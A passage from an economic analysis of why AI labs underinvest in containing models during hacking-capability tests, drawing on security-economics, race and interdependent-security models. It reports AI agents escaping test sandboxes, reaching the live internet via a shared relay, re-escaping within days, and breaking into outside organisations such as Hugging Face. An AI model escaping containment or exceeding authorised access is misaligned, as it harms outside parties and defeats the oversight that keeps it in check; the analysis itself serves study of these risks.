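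Willemson started with risks that a firm can eliminate for a finite sum. If each dollar removes about as much risk as the one before, it makes sense to keep spending until no risk remains. The washing machine hose is a simple example, since it was worth buying at half the expected loss across both flats.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that the 37% rule does hold if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This is stricter than Gordon and Loeb's condition, which only required each dollar to remove less risk in absolute terms. Lelarge motivates it with a firm that chooses among independent protections and buys the most cost-effective first. A review of the field in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with proving the rule in full generality,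 but Willemson's counterexamples mean that any such proof must rely on some extra condition like Lelarge's.

Containment probably does not meet this condition. Its parts often depend heavily on one another, as the shared relay at OpenAI and the open connection at Irregular showed. If a lab closes nine of ten routes to the internet, a capable agent may find the tenth, so the last bit of spending could do more good than all the rest. A lab in that position might sensibly spend well over 37% of its expected loss.

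### Do breaches cost firms much?

The worked example assumed that the lab would bear only a tenth of the harm. Research on ordinary data breaches gives some support to the idea that firms lose little. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, Romanosky (2016) drew on a sample of more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, which was roughly what such a firm spent each year on computer security. Those figures would give a manager little reason to spend much more.

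Studies of share prices find larger losses, at least in the worst cases. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, measured how share prices moved after news of an incident. The average loss in market value was about $498 million, but the median was about $15 million, because a few very large losses accounted for much of the total. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that when attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders' losses were much larger than the firm's direct costs.

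The Gordon–Loeb model depends on the average loss from a breach, so a lab that budgeted for a typical breach would spend too little even to protect itself. All these estimates are uncertain. Large, productive firms attract more attackers but can also afford better defences, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a breach from the effects of a firm's size and productivity.

This research is also hard to apply to AI labs because it measures what a breach costs the firm that attackers broke into, which in July was Hugging Face and not OpenAI. It is therefore a better guide to part of the harm to outsiders than to the lab's own loss. If a typical victim loses only $200,000, a lab that ignores that loss isn't ignoring much, which weakens the economic argument. But the estimates leave out harm to the victim's own customers, and one faulty test can affect several organisations. The rare,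 very costly cases would also weigh heavily in any sensible estimate of the harm to outsiders.

OpenAI's losses in 2026 look much larger than those of a typical breached firm. It halted training, shelved a release and took on continuing costs for monitoring and isolation. OpenAI has not published a total, but for a company that depends on releasing better models, the losses were very probably far above $200,000. If the lab in the example expected to lose $500 million from a breach instead of $100 million, and outsiders still stood to lose $900 million, the best spending level for the lab would rise to $12.1 million, and the best level for everyone would be $21.7 million. The lab would then spend 56% of what is best for everyone, up from 24%.

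Not everything OpenAI spent and gave up after July was a loss from the breach. OpenAI also slowed down because Astra appeared to be reaching the company's threshold for critical hacking ability, which would have called for stronger controls even if no model had escaped. The company chose how long the pauses would last, and some of the money it spent during them went to work it could have done earlier.

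Even allowing for this, the assumption that a lab loses little when a model escapes is hard to defend in OpenAI's case. If OpenAI had expected losses on this scale, its own interest would probably have justified more containment before July, including monitors on the hacking tests. The harm to outsiders therefore can't fully explain why it didn't do more. OpenAI may have underestimated the chance of a breach or how much it would lose from one. It may also have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly, though how much it changed afterwards suggests that it no longer thinks the old level of protection was adequate.

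### Where the model fits badly

Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities their model needs. This is especially hard for labs, because they have few past escapes to learn from and each new AI model may behave differently from the last. The effectiveness of spending, α, is just as uncertain. If α were 0.05 in the example instead of 0.5, the lab would spend nothing, while the best level for everyone would be about $43 million. If α were 5, the lab would spend $1.8 million and the best level would be $6.1 million. The lab spends too little in every case, but nobody could use the model to set an actual budget without a much better estimate of α.

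The shape of the formula is also uncertain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematically identical formula for the cost of accidents such as toxic output or bad advice from a chatbot. Machine learning research gives some support for that use, because it suggests that errors decline in a regular way as a model trains on more data. That reasoning doesn't apply to sandboxes, because a single mistake can make a secure sandbox useless.

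The model also excludes catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about its average loss, so it would treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. They say this becomes unrealistic for very large losses, which people will pay more than the average to avoid, and that they did not intend the model for national assets. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. If an escaped AI model could cause damage on that scale, the $18 million in the example would be too low even with the right probabilities. But a lab's private loss can't be much greater than the value of the company.

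The model also leaves out time. Its firm makes one decision about one threat, whereas a lab runs thousands of tests and can change its defences between them. One extension, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), adapts the model to attacks that come in bursts, which is closer to what happened at Irregular.

Gordon and Loeb's framework fits AI labs worst in its treatment of the attacker. They assume that a firm can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't change how often they occur. A lab can change how often they occur because the attacker is its own AI model. The lab decides which model to test, how often and with which safeguards, so it can reduce the risk by running fewer dangerous tests as well as by building better containment. But if it runs fewer of these tests, it learns less about what the model can do.

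This option would matter most if AI models became very hard to contain. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, the remaining probability is *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1, and protection becomes extremely expensive as *v* approaches 1. In one of their numerical examples, spending is worthwhile only when *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little. Applied literally to a lab, this would mean spending nothing on containing the models most likely to escape. It would be more sensible for the lab to postpone testing those models until it has a better way to contain them, but the formula doesn't include that option.

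How much a lab should spend also depends on whether the attacker adapts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who decides how much to invest in the attack. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the amount calculated with the original model is generally too low. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within days of losing the old one, although they weren't managing a budget. A lab that assumes its opponent won't adapt will probably spend too little.

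Better AI models can also help the defence. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment, reach the live internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If these models find weaknesses faster than engineers could, each dollar spent on containment will buy more protection. But if the models under test improve faster than the defences, a lab will have to spend more on containment with each new model to keep the risk from rising.

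## Why containment work earns little reward

OpenAI's losses after July were probably large enough that more containment beforehand would have been in its own interest. A lab may invest less than even its own interest justifies because people inside and outside it struggle to tell whether its containment is good. A lab that runs a capability evaluation such as ExploitGym can report how many tasks its model solved, compare the number with a rival's and put it in a launch announcement. When containment is good, the result is that no incident happens, but careless labs also go most weeks without an incident.

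### Markets where buyers can't see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality affects a market. Owners know whether their car is good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a numerical example. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car accepts that, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

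With many grades of car, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's own version, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* want to sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, even though each car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

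Suppose two labs sell equally capable models, and one spends $18 million on containment while the other spends nothing. Customers who can't tell the labs apart pay them the same, so the careful lab is $18 million worse off unless the containment prevents a breach. Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge a whole group by its average, the return on good quality goes mainly to the group. If one lab's care makes people trust AI testing in general a little more, its rivals benefit too.

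The comparison with used cars assumes that the lab knows how good its own containment is. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, doubts that sellers of security know how good their products are. A seller can check that a burglar alarm beeps, but not that it will stop a burglar, who will look for whatever the test missed. The 2026 incidents support Grigg's view. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test machines were offline, and OpenAI took 11 days to learn that its agents were back on the internet.

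If Grigg is right, a careful lab has a harder problem than the owner of a good car, because it has to find out whether its containment works before it can convince anyone else. Finding and fixing flaws doesn't show that the containment works. If a system has a million flaws and a team has found 100,000 of them, there is only a 10% chance that the team has found the one an attacker uses.

### Customers are rarely the victims

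Unlike the buyer of a bad car, a lab's customers mostly don't suffer when the product fails in testing and a model escapes. When this happened in July, the main victim was Hugging Face, not OpenAI's customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft.

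Customers' inability to see how secure a lab is therefore explains less about containment than about most other kinds of security. Even if they could see exactly how secure each lab's tests were, many wouldn't pay much extra for better containment. They have some interest in it, since a breach may delay the next model, and a lab that is careless with its tests may also be careless with customers' data. But these are weak reasons to choose a more expensive or less capable model.

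Anderson's evidence from cash machines suggests that who bears the loss matters a great deal. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries spent more on security than American banks, but they became careless and had much more fraud.

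### What a lab rewards its staff for

Managers face the hidden-quality problem with their own employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding the measured task encourages effort on it but draws attention away from the rest. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity and writing and more on whatever is in the exam, and factory workers paid per item may neglect the machines.

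In a made-up example, an engineer divides a five-day week between building evaluations and securing the environment they run in. To the lab, *x* days of evaluation work are worth 10*x* − *x*² thousand dollars, and *y* days of containment work are worth 8*y* − *y*² thousand dollars. The best split is three days on evaluations, worth $21,000, and two on containment, worth $12,000.

An engineer on a fixed salary who likes both tasks equally will follow this split if the manager asks for it. Then the lab starts paying a bonus for each day's worth of evaluation work, which it can count, but not for containment, which it can't. The engineer takes some pride in doing the job properly, so moving *d* days from containment to evaluation feels as bad as losing 50*d*² dollars. With a bonus of $100 a day, the engineer gains 100*d* dollars by moving *d* days, and the best choice is to move one day. With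 a bonus of $200 a day, the best choice is to move both days.

| Bonus per day of evaluation work | Days on evaluations | Days on containment | Value of the week's work to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | $33,000 |
| $100 | 4 | 1 | $31,000 |
| $200 | 5 | 0 | $25,000 |

The larger bonus costs the lab $1,000 a week in pay and $8,000 in lost value. An engineer with no pride in the work would abandon containment for any bonus. These values exclude harm to outsiders. Unlike the externality, this problem can lead a lab to put less effort into containment than would serve its own interests.

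The lab could restore the balance by paying an equal bonus for containment, if it could measure that work. But a poor measure makes pay depend on luck, and workers want compensation for that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the compensation for a bonus on a single measure is ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the bonus per unit and σ is the typical error in the measure. If *r* is 0.0001 and the bonus is $200 a day, an error of one day costs the lab $2 a week, and an error of 20 days costs $800 a week. Recovering $8,000 of work would still justify the larger cost, but the lab could recover the same work for nothing by dropping the evaluation bonus. Counting incidents would be an especially bad measure, because it would reward staff for not looking for them.

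Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one task well and objectively. They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and restricting the competing task directly. A rule that no test can start until someone else has approved the environment is one such restriction, and it doesn't require a score for containment.

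Separating the jobs has a drawback for the containment engineers. The theory recommends stronger rewards for whoever has the measurable job, so the containment engineers would get flatter pay and probably fewer chances to impress anyone. Their work could end up with low status even if everybody agreed that it was important. Money isn't the only reward. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how his research moved from bonuses towards the many non-financial ways firms steer their staff. In a lab, these presumably include promotion, a named place on a paper and access to computing power.

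This theory could also apply to UK AISI, since its staff produce findings about what models can do. But in its account, the institute blamed its lapse on an outdated judgement about risk and did not mention how it rewards staff.

### What insiders and ratings show

The best-known evidence from inside a lab comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The dispute was about research into how models behave, not test environments, but it suggests that a lab can give low priority to work whose benefits are distant, even after a public promise.

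The 2026 record covers what staff did in more detail than what the labs rewarded. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June. They may have done so because they got credit for finishing tests and none for stopping one, or because they misjudged an unfamiliar risk. Labs don't generally publish how they reward the people who build test environments, so the multitask explanation is plausible but largely untested.

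Independent ratings cover more companies. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four had fallen and only Meta had risen. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the July report also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Earlier results were also poor. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported that the institute had found some incremental progress but also dangerous gaps in risk assessment and in companies' plans for controlling their systems. *It's 'kind of jarring'*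 (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades in December 2025.

The July index suggests that outsiders struggle to judge a lab's containment. The institute published it on 7 July, the day before OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. By then a Claude model had already broken into an outside organisation during a test, and Anthropic had not yet found out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade in that category. The seven experts who set the grades worked from public data and whatever the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so they could hardly have known about the break-in. None of the index's six categories is specifically about containment, and the one with the most indicators is information sharing, so a customer who used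 the grades to choose a lab would have learned very little about its sandboxes, though a good deal about its openness.

Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral said the criteria didn't suit its approach to building models. That may be fair, since the grades reflect one campaigning organisation's view of what matters. But a company that expected to lose many customers over a failing grade would probably have answered.

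### Tsoy's model of a provider and its customers

Customers care about safety when accidents harm them. Tsoy models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the harm falls on the agency rather than the provider. The provider still has a reason to improve safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

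First, the provider chooses how much safety training to do, *n*. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, chooses how much safety training to add, *k*, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much accidents can add to it. β is how quickly training reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's own task.

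The provider may underinvest because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. If the firms pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the provider invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, where φ is its bargaining power. When φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider doesn't receive the extra money.

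Competition gives each firm more to gain from safety than the industry as a whole, because a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give each firm a safety level about 53% above the one that would maximise industry profit. But competition also reduces profits, and Tsoy finds that more competition can lower total investment in safety.

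Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic errors or test environments. Applied to containment, it predicts even less investment. The provider earns money from safety only because accidents hurt its customers. When an AI model escapes from a test, the customers lose little, so *b* is close to zero, and at zero neither side invests. A real lab would still invest something to avoid its own losses. But it can't expect to recover the money through higher prices, and its customers can't make up the shortfall as the travel agencies can, because they have no access to the lab's test environment.

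### Safety as a selling point

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names. If a branded product disappoints customers, they can punish the seller by buying from someone else next time. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, so it has more to lose from a breach, which may be part of why it searched its past tests for escapes.

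Labs earn a reputation for safety through what customers notice, though, such as a model's refusals, a published safety policy or a cautious release. Customers notice containment mainly when it fails, so a lab that searches its records thoroughly may look worse than one that never searched, which is a reason not to search. Anthropic's disclosure went against that incentive, but other labs can't be sure customers will credit them for doing the same.

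Grigg discusses the economist Michael Spence's idea that a signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. Publishing a safety policy is about as hard for a careless lab as for a careful one, but letting outsiders read its test logs is harder for a careless lab because they will find more problems. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access only after the breach.

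Large customers could demand this kind of proof before anything goes wrong. A bank or government department has staff who can ask hard questions, and its contracts are large enough to give a lab reason to answer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) said that the grades raised new questions about vendors' governance, but there is little public evidence that large customers make secure testing a condition of purchase. A bank is more likely to ask what happens to its own data. Governments have more reason to ask about testing, because an escaped model could harm their citizens.

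Proof of containment is also only as reliable as the person who checks it. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure computer products. Under the older one, the Orange Book, the US government carried out the evaluations it relied on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had a reason to shop around for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the newer scheme and thought it had proved satisfactory in none of them. Contract terms can make containment more visible, but a lab that picks its own examiner may get a certificate without a rigorous check.

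### Dangerous capability as publicity

Labs might also gain from announcing that their models are dangerous. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, recalls a rumour in Congress that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were really marketing, but doesn't claim to know whether it was true. An engineer can sincerely believe that a new model is a serious threat. Nobody can prove or refute this beforehand, and the warning is good publicity whether or not it is correct.

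If a breach also publicizes a model's power, the publicity offsets part of the lab's loss. In the worked example with the Gordon–Loeb formula, if a breach that cost the lab $100 million also brought it publicity worth $50 million, the lab's optimal spending on containment would fall from $4.3 million to about $2.5 million.

The benefit seems unlikely to be anywhere near that large. A lab can advertise a model's hacking skill with a test score, so a breach adds little publicity and does the lab a lot of harm. OpenAI, for example, stopped training and shelved a release. Even a warning without a breach can hurt a lab's business. NDTV reports that Anthropic first released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations, and that in June the US government blocked it from supplying the model to foreigners for more than two weeks. Exclusivity may have added to the model's appeal, but a lab probably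 wouldn't want a government ban for the publicity.

Talk of powerful models may distract people from poor containment. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype after the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's first announcement called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", which draws attention to what the models did rather than to the shared login and missed alerts. If the public attributes an escape to a model's brilliance, the lab suffers less for its weak environment, and a rival with a strong one gets less credit for it. OpenAI's technical report in August partly corrected this by describing the company's own mistakes at length, but the first account had been circulating for about five weeks by then.

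## How rivals and shared contractors change a lab's spending

Containment slows research, and delay hurts a lab more when a rival can use the time to overtake it. How much a lab should spend on containment therefore depends partly on what other labs do. Economists have studied this with models of races, in which taking care slows a competitor down, and models of interdependent security, in which one firm's risk depends partly on how well other firms protect themselves.

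### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

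A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, so the extra risk costs it ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

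*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with μ = 1, meaning a team gains as much from abandoning all precautions as from the largest possible lead in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If each team knows everyone's |
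|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger because each is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by being careless. Enmity between teams also adds to the danger because losing is worse for them. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

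More teams can also make a race safer. The chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five if capability matters far more than risk-taking (μ = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Most of the differences between the model and a real testing environment make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, whereas an AI model can escape from any lab's test, including a losing lab's. A disaster in the model also leaves every team with nothing, which gives even a ruthless team some reason to be careful, whereas a real lab usually survives a breach. On the other hand, the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but OpenAI's pauses after July may have delayed it more than better monitoring beforehand would have.

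*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but repeated unsafe choices built up a risk to the participant making them, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. They risked only their own payoff, whereas a lab with weak containment also puts outsiders at risk, so the lab has even less reason to hold back.

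### How labs respond to one another

Real labs can watch their rivals and adjust. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identified five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts the others to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone is careful, loses little if it alone is careful, gains little if it alone is careless, and loses a lot if everyone is careless. They think companies sometimes underestimate how far their interests agree. Trust is the hardest condition to meet for containment, because a lab can't see how good its rivals' sandboxes are.

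If racing is a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a slower race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is such a dilemma, arguing that it increases the racer's own risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab might want to slow down if others did too.

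At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each permanently stop development. When the risk is high enough compared with the profits from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

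If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. They may never stop if each learns of the other's decision slowly, or if each suspects that its rival is the sort of firm that never stops. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first.

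The same economists published a second model in September. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can arrive at a rate λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If λ is constant, the results are:

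- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is stable;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable;
- above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with safety. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms cooperate less easily when they can hide new models until release, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Labs run many of their most dangerous tests before release, while a model can still be hidden.

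These results suggest that labs will find it harder to cooperate on containment than on avoiding extinction. In both models, firms slow down because a disaster would ruin all of them. An ordinary test breach harms the lab responsible much more than its rivals, so labs have a much weaker shared reason to be careful.

Another 2026 model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn), predicts that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect the prize to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a firm that quits still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going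 slower, its rivals should slow down as well. Giving firms more resources always speeds up the race, but it can also make the race safer when there are few firms.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. Firms may also wait too long to deploy, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

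Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the labs' hurry comes from rivalry and how much from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses every human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A limit on research that applied to all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not as much.

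Gan's split between the two causes depends on which one is removed first. Averaged over both orders, rivalry accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures show how the model works but are poor evidence about real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of rivalry that makes labs devote half their computing to research, so in the model, rivalry accounts for any haste that the other forces don't. The main analysis also holds safety effort fixed, so the labs choose how fast to go but not how much to spend on protection.

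### When safer technology leads to riskier use

Better containment may tempt a lab to take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They found that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can encourage them to use them. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel the safety improvement or even increase overall danger.

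Something similar could happen in testing. Suppose a new sandbox halves the chance of an escape in each run. A lab that responds by running three times as many dangerous tests should expect about 50% more escapes than before. The extra tests may still be worthwhile because the lab learns more about its models, but a larger containment budget doesn't guarantee fewer escapes. Rivalry makes labs more likely to run the extra tests, since a lab under pressure will tend to use any safety margin to go faster.

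Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. If the competitors are very hostile and the one behind is nearly as capable as the leader, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the risk falls once it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the one behind is much weaker, it holds back until it catches up. Laboratories are presumably less hostile to one another than enemy states, so these results may not apply directly to them.

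### Interdependent security

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt to the flight in London, and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use the case in *Interdependent Security* to introduce a general problem. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that doesn't.

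In a two-lab version of their model, each lab can pay 9 for protection that stops breaches in its own tests. An unprotected lab has a 10% chance of a breach that costs it 100, and a 20% chance of a breach that costs the other lab 100, even if the other lab is protected. A lab harmed by both its own breach and the other lab's still loses only 100.

If the other lab protects itself, protection saves a lab an expected 10 by removing a 10% chance of losing 100. If the other lab doesn't, there is a 20% chance that a breach there will cost the first lab 100 anyway, in which case avoiding its own breach saves nothing. Protection then saves only 80% of 10, or 8. Since protection costs 9, each lab is better off protecting itself only if the other does. The table gives a lab's total expected cost.

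| | Other lab protects itself | Other lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This lab protects itself | 9 | 29 |
| This lab doesn't | 10 | 28 |

Both labs protecting themselves and neither doing so are stable outcomes, because in each case a lab that changes course alone loses more. The two labs together lose 18 if both protect themselves and 56 if neither does, but a lab that protects itself while the other doesn't raises its own loss from 28 to 29. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each lab would gain by dropping its protection while the other kept it.

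The labs could also escape the bad outcome if one of them protected itself first. The other would then be choosing between 9 and 10 and would follow, but only if it could tell that the first was protected. Labs can't see one another's test environments, so a lab that would match a careful rival may never learn that it has one.

More labs can make the problem worse. Kunreuther and Heal's airlines partly avoid this because a dangerous bag can go to only one other airline, and each added airline makes any particular one a less likely destination. Public anger wouldn't be limited to one other AI lab in the same way. If each unprotected lab independently had a 20% chance of harming all the others, protection for one of five labs would be worth 10 × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1, when none of the other four had it. Kunreuther and Heal note that in computer networks and blocks of flats, where a virus or fire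 can spread to everyone, the incentive to invest in protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

The same arithmetic shows how a few labs could change the behaviour of the rest. Suppose protection costs 6. A lab with three or four unprotected rivals won't buy it, because it is worth at most about 5.1 to that lab. But if two of the five labs protect themselves, each of the others has only two unprotected rivals, and protection becomes worth 6.4. One buys it, which makes it more valuable to the remaining two, and they buy it too. Economists call this tipping, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out the conditions for it when firms differ. A customer or regulator might therefore need to persuade only some of the labs.

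### When one lab's breach hurts the whole industry

A breach at one lab can lead the public to distrust all labs, or a government to restrict them all. The effect on containment spending depends on how the losses combine. A strict new law fits Kunreuther and Heal's assumption well, because once a rival's breach has brought in the law, a careful lab has to comply too and loses some of the benefit of its care.

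Lost customers don't fit this pattern as well. If a lab loses some customers after each of its own breaches, regardless of what the other lab does, then protection is worth 10 in both columns of the example. If customers leave the careless lab for the careful one, protection is worth more when the rival goes without it. But customers would have to know which lab is careless, and they often can't tell until after a breach.

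In 2026 governments and companies responded partly at the industry level. In September six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them all to the same kinds of controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties, and it isn't clear how much the test breaches contributed to it. The costs easiest to trace to the July breach fell on OpenAI itself.

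That suggests the chance of serious harm from a rival's breach is well below the 20% in the example. At 5%, two labs would face the bad outcome only if protection cost between 9.5 and 10. Both would buy it if it cost less than that, and neither would if it cost more. Shared blame probably explains only a little of the underinvestment so far, but it would explain more if governments treated the next breach as a reason to restrict every lab.

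### Free riding on a shared contractor

Labs that hire the same contractor are exposed to the same mistakes, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found when a single fault at Irregular left test machines connected to the live internet. If one client discovers an open connection and the contractor closes it, every other client is safer without having paid for the check. Each lab can therefore free ride on the others' checks.

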